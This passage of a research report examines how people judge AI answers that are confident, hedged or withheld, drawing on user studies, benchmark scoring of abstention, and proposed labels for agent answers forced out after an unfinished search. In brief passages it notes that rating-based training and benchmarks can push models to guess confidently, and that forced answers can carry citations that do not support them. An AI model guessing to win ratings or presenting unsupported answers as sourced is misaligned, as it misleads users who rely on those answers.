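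The firm also counts abstention in a widely used ranking, which is part of the remedy Kalai and colleagues proposed. Its main index of model ability gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to a low guessing rate, which can help a cautious model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the index partly to less guessing.

However, combining accuracy and guessing rate in one index can lower a model's score when it learns a new answer. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one of the roughly nine questions per 100 that it now declines. It would have 12 errors among 20 misses instead of 21, so its guessing rate would rise from 57% to 60%. At the index's weights, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for guessing, so its score would fall slightly. The net score does not have this problem, because a new right answer always adds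 a point.

The test allows no tools, so it does not measure how often an agent with a working search engine would guess. It is more informative about an agent that has only its memory to rely on after its search fails. Even then, a low guessing rate helps only if the harness accepts abstentions. Gemini 4 Argon leaves about half of the questions without a full answer, and a harness that always required one would turn those replies into guesses too.

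## How users judge a confident answer, a hedged answer and no answer

The value of a fallback also depends on what people do with it. Researchers measure both trust and reliance, which *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes. Trust is a person's attitude to the system, usually measured with a rating. Reliance is what the person does, such as submitting the system's answer as their own. The two don't always change together.

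### Most readers cannot pick out the wrong answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. Each person read 40 answers and estimated how likely each was to be right. Participants saw the model's explanation but not its confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

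People who read the models' usual explanations gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one 59 to 60% of the time. Guessing would do this 50% of the time, and the models' own confidence did it 75 to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore left out most of the useful information in the models' confidence.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. People had more confidence in long ones (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in short ones (24 to 34 words), and least in a single sentence giving only the answer and the model's confidence. The extra text did not help them judge, as they scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the single sentence.

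The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. That is similar to the 56.4% that Wang and colleagues measured when they interrupted models' reasoning and forced an answer. The models are old, but the mix of right and wrong answers is realistic for unfinished runs.

### Explanations, links and who opens them

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested which parts of a reply make people accept it. Their 308 participants answered hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta suggested an answer, with or without an explanation and with or without three links. These are the shares of people who submitted Theta's answer:

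| What came with the answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Wrong answers did well partly because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong. An explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links helped people reject wrong answers, but they led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages where a reader could find the correct answer. A forced answer often comes from a run that never found such a page.

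Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. This difference may be because more careful people open more links.

Contradictions in the explanations also helped people reject wrong answers. For example, Theta's wrong answer about Brazil gave populations of 213 million and 430 million, and the first is only about half the second. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

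Citations can raise trust even when they have nothing to do with the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. Trust averaged 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Some participants saw random citations, taken from other people's questions. Ding and colleagues write that these also raised trust, but their figures imply a gain of only about 0.13 points, a third of the gain from relevant citations.

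Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it, and they did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations. People who checked gave lower ratings, but this is a correlation, and they may have checked because they already doubted the answer.

In this experiment, ChatGPT wrote its reply first and the website then searched for pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations had no influence on the answer. A harness could add citations in the same way to an answer the model gave from memory.

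For the bridge question, a finished run and a forced one could both return "She was 36 when the bridge opened", two sentences about Edith Marlow's career and a link to the local history page. In the forced run, that page confirms the architect and the year but not her age. If the two replies have the same length, tone and citations, a reader can tell them apart only by opening the page, which most readers will not do.

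### When a doubtful answer is worse than none

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. In two of those groups, half the replies began with a hedge. Everyone could search the web.

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Wish to use the AI (1 to 5) |
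|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

People without the AI scored about 10 points higher on accuracy than people who saw its unhedged replies. They were also faster, at 1.57 minutes per question compared with 2.13, even though they searched the web for 93% of the questions. On questions like these, users would probably do better with an error notice than with an answer that is right half the time. Many of the forced answers in earlier experiments were right less than half the time. The comparison is not exact because, unlike users who get an error notice, the group without AI had not first waited for a failed search.

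Declining can also deprive users of a useful answer, particularly when they have nowhere else to look. Steyvers and colleagues cite a test in which people without specialist knowledge got 35% of multiple-choice questions right. The two models that answered similar questions in their own study were right 50% and 55% of the time. When participants overruled the model, their answers were right 33% of the time and the model's 39%. Most people would have done worse if the model had declined these questions.

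The accuracy of a forced answer has to be compared with what the user could find without it. Someone asking about the Corran Road bridge could write to a local archive. A user with a late-night question about a drug interaction might have only a search engine, but the medical experiment suggests that this can be enough.

### What a hedge does

In the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, adding "I'm not sure, but..." to answers raised users' accuracy by almost 9 points. This is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

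Part of the explanation is that the AI was wrong so often that relying on it less was bound to help. If it had been right 90% of the time, random hedges could easily have lowered accuracy. Participants also searched the web more often after a hedged reply (34.1%) than after an unhedged one (23.0%). They did about equally well on both kinds of reply (75.7% and 73.6% correct), so seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with every reply.

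The impersonal hedge, "It's not clear, but...", did not significantly change the group's overall agreement or accuracy. On individual replies, though, agreement was lower with the hedge (70.9%) than without it (84.7%). Unlike the first-person version, the impersonal hedge did not reduce people's wish to use the system.

To study informative hedges, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, for example "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. With these hedges, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, because they had no other knowledge to use. The medical participants could search the web, which may be why hedging improved their answers.

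The effect of a hedge also depends on its wording and on what follows it. *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 study of trivia questions, measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 16% after an admission of some uncertainty followed by a guess, 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% after "I am sure it's". The groups were small, at about 25 people each.

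In the medical experiment, by contrast, people still agreed with 73.4% of the replies that began "I'm not sure, but...". Agreement is a looser measure, since people can reach the same answer on their own. But those replies also gave a full explanation with links, and both can make an answer more convincing. If a forced answer opens with a hedge but continues confidently for three paragraphs, the hedge may lose much of its benefit.

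### How people react to no answer

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared users' satisfaction with correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. Each of the 599 participants read 18 questions with replies and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Participants in one group saw no refusals, those in two other groups saw two each, and those in the remaining two groups saw four each. In one of the two-refusal groups and one of the four-refusal groups, the AI explained that it had not found enough relevant information or had found conflicting information.

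The published averages imply satisfaction of about 3.8 for correct answers and 3.0 for wrong ones. Refusals scored much lower:

| Refusals among the 18 replies | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

People preferred wrong answers to refusals even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason for a refusal helped when refusals were rare, but the effect was not significant when there were four. It made no difference which of the two reasons people saw.

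Participants had not asked the questions themselves, and nothing depended on the answers. Someone who repeats a wrong age in a printed guide to the bridge may later wish the system had declined to answer. Still, many products collect ratings just after a reply, as this experiment did. Nahar and colleagues warn that training models on such ratings may teach them to guess. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive in benchmarks.

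Refusals neither damaged nor improved the system's reputation in this short test. At the end, participants rated the system on 13 items, including trust, usefulness and whether they would use it again, and the five groups did not differ significantly. Participants also rated the answers it did give as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused, so users may not think better of a system for being cautious.

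The exception was people who strongly dislike uncertainty. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They also rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than wrong ones, compared with 0.93 for people who tolerate uncertainty well, so they may be less likely to notice a wrong answer.

### Whether people keep listening

A system that sometimes declines to answer might lose influence when it does answer. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. One group got AI advice every time. The other got the reply "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers counted how often each group changed its choice to follow the AI's advice on the last two decisions.

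Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53.3% followed the advice if the AI had sometimes given no advice, compared with 38.2% if it had always given advice. Among everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The AI's silences seem to have kept self-rated experts from following its advice less over time. When these experts had started with a poor choice, those who always got advice followed it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. Among those whose AI sometimes stayed silent, the rate rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that constant advice is tiring to evaluate, and experts did report less mental effort with the selective AI. But they estimate that the reduced effort accounts for only about 2.3 points of the increase.

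The researchers chose at random when the AI would give no advice, and all the advice it did give was correct, so the result comes from receiving advice selectively rather than from receiving better advice. They had also told participants that the AI would give advice when its input was judged to be beneficial. A user who sees "No advice available." after a search has visibly failed might be less understanding.

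*Learning from AVA* (2026) reports interviews with users of AVA, a research assistant for development policy. One user found its "I don't know" replies very useful, while another would switch to Google if it kept giving them. A third wanted AVA to suggest where else to look, as a helpful person would. Switching to Google may be the best outcome for a user whose question AVA cannot answer, even though it is a loss for the product.

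This evidence doesn't show how many people stop using a system that often declines to answer. The experiments lasted about 15 to 20 minutes, and saying that you would use a system again is different from returning to it next month. Records of real conversations cover longer periods, but according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, they show what users type next and omit most of what users believe and decide.

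### Labels for a forced answer

A label can restore the cue that a forced answer lacks. Researchers have tested some kinds of label with people, but mostly in other settings.

*PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for questions about research papers that shows which claims in an answer have evidence behind them, much like a list of what the system checked. The 26 participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail than with an ordinary interface, but they did not rely on the model significantly less. With so few people, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

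Kim, Liao and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which showing confidence as a percentage improved people's performance on classification and question answering. They also warn that people, including experts, often misread numerical uncertainty. The percentage also has to be accurate, which is hard to ensure when a harness has cut the model off early.

| Label | Example | Closest test with people | Result |
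|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but about 36." | Kim, Liao and colleagues, on medical answers | More correct answers, less wish to use the system |
| Reason for failing | "I couldn't find enough information." | Nahar and colleagues, on refusals | Higher satisfaction if refusals were rare |
| List of what was checked | "Opening year: found. Birth year: not found." | *PaperTrail*, on research papers | Lower trust, no significant change in reliance |
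| Stated confidence | "About 36 (40% likely to be right)." | Bansal and colleagues, on earlier AI systems | Better performance |
| Notice of an unfinished search | "The search ended before it found her birth year." | None of these experiments | Unknown |

The notice of an unfinished search is the only one of these labels that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. It is impersonal, like "It's not clear, but...", so it might lower agreement with the labelled answer without putting people off the system. Unlike the hedges in the medical experiment, it would also give users real information. These are reasons to expect the notice to work, but they don't show that it does.

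The label's effect will probably depend on how often it appears. In the test of the knowledge-graph agent described earlier, a limit of 10 tool calls left more than 40% of runs unfinished. Giving a reason no longer helped significantly once refusals reached 22% of replies, and users might also ignore a label that appears on four answers in ten. A designer whose agent leaves that many runs unfinished would do better to raise the limit.

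The label also has to agree with the rest of the reply. For the bridge question, the harness could return: "The search ended early. Marlow designed the bridge, which opened in 1931. I found no birth year. She qualified in 1919, so she may have been about 36." Each link would go beside the fact it supports, with none beside the age. This keeps the reply short and shows the reader which part is a guess.

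This would not be hard to test. Researchers could take real forced answers, show the notice to half of the users and let everyone search the web. They could then compare how many people in each group got the right answer, how long they took and how many came back the following week.
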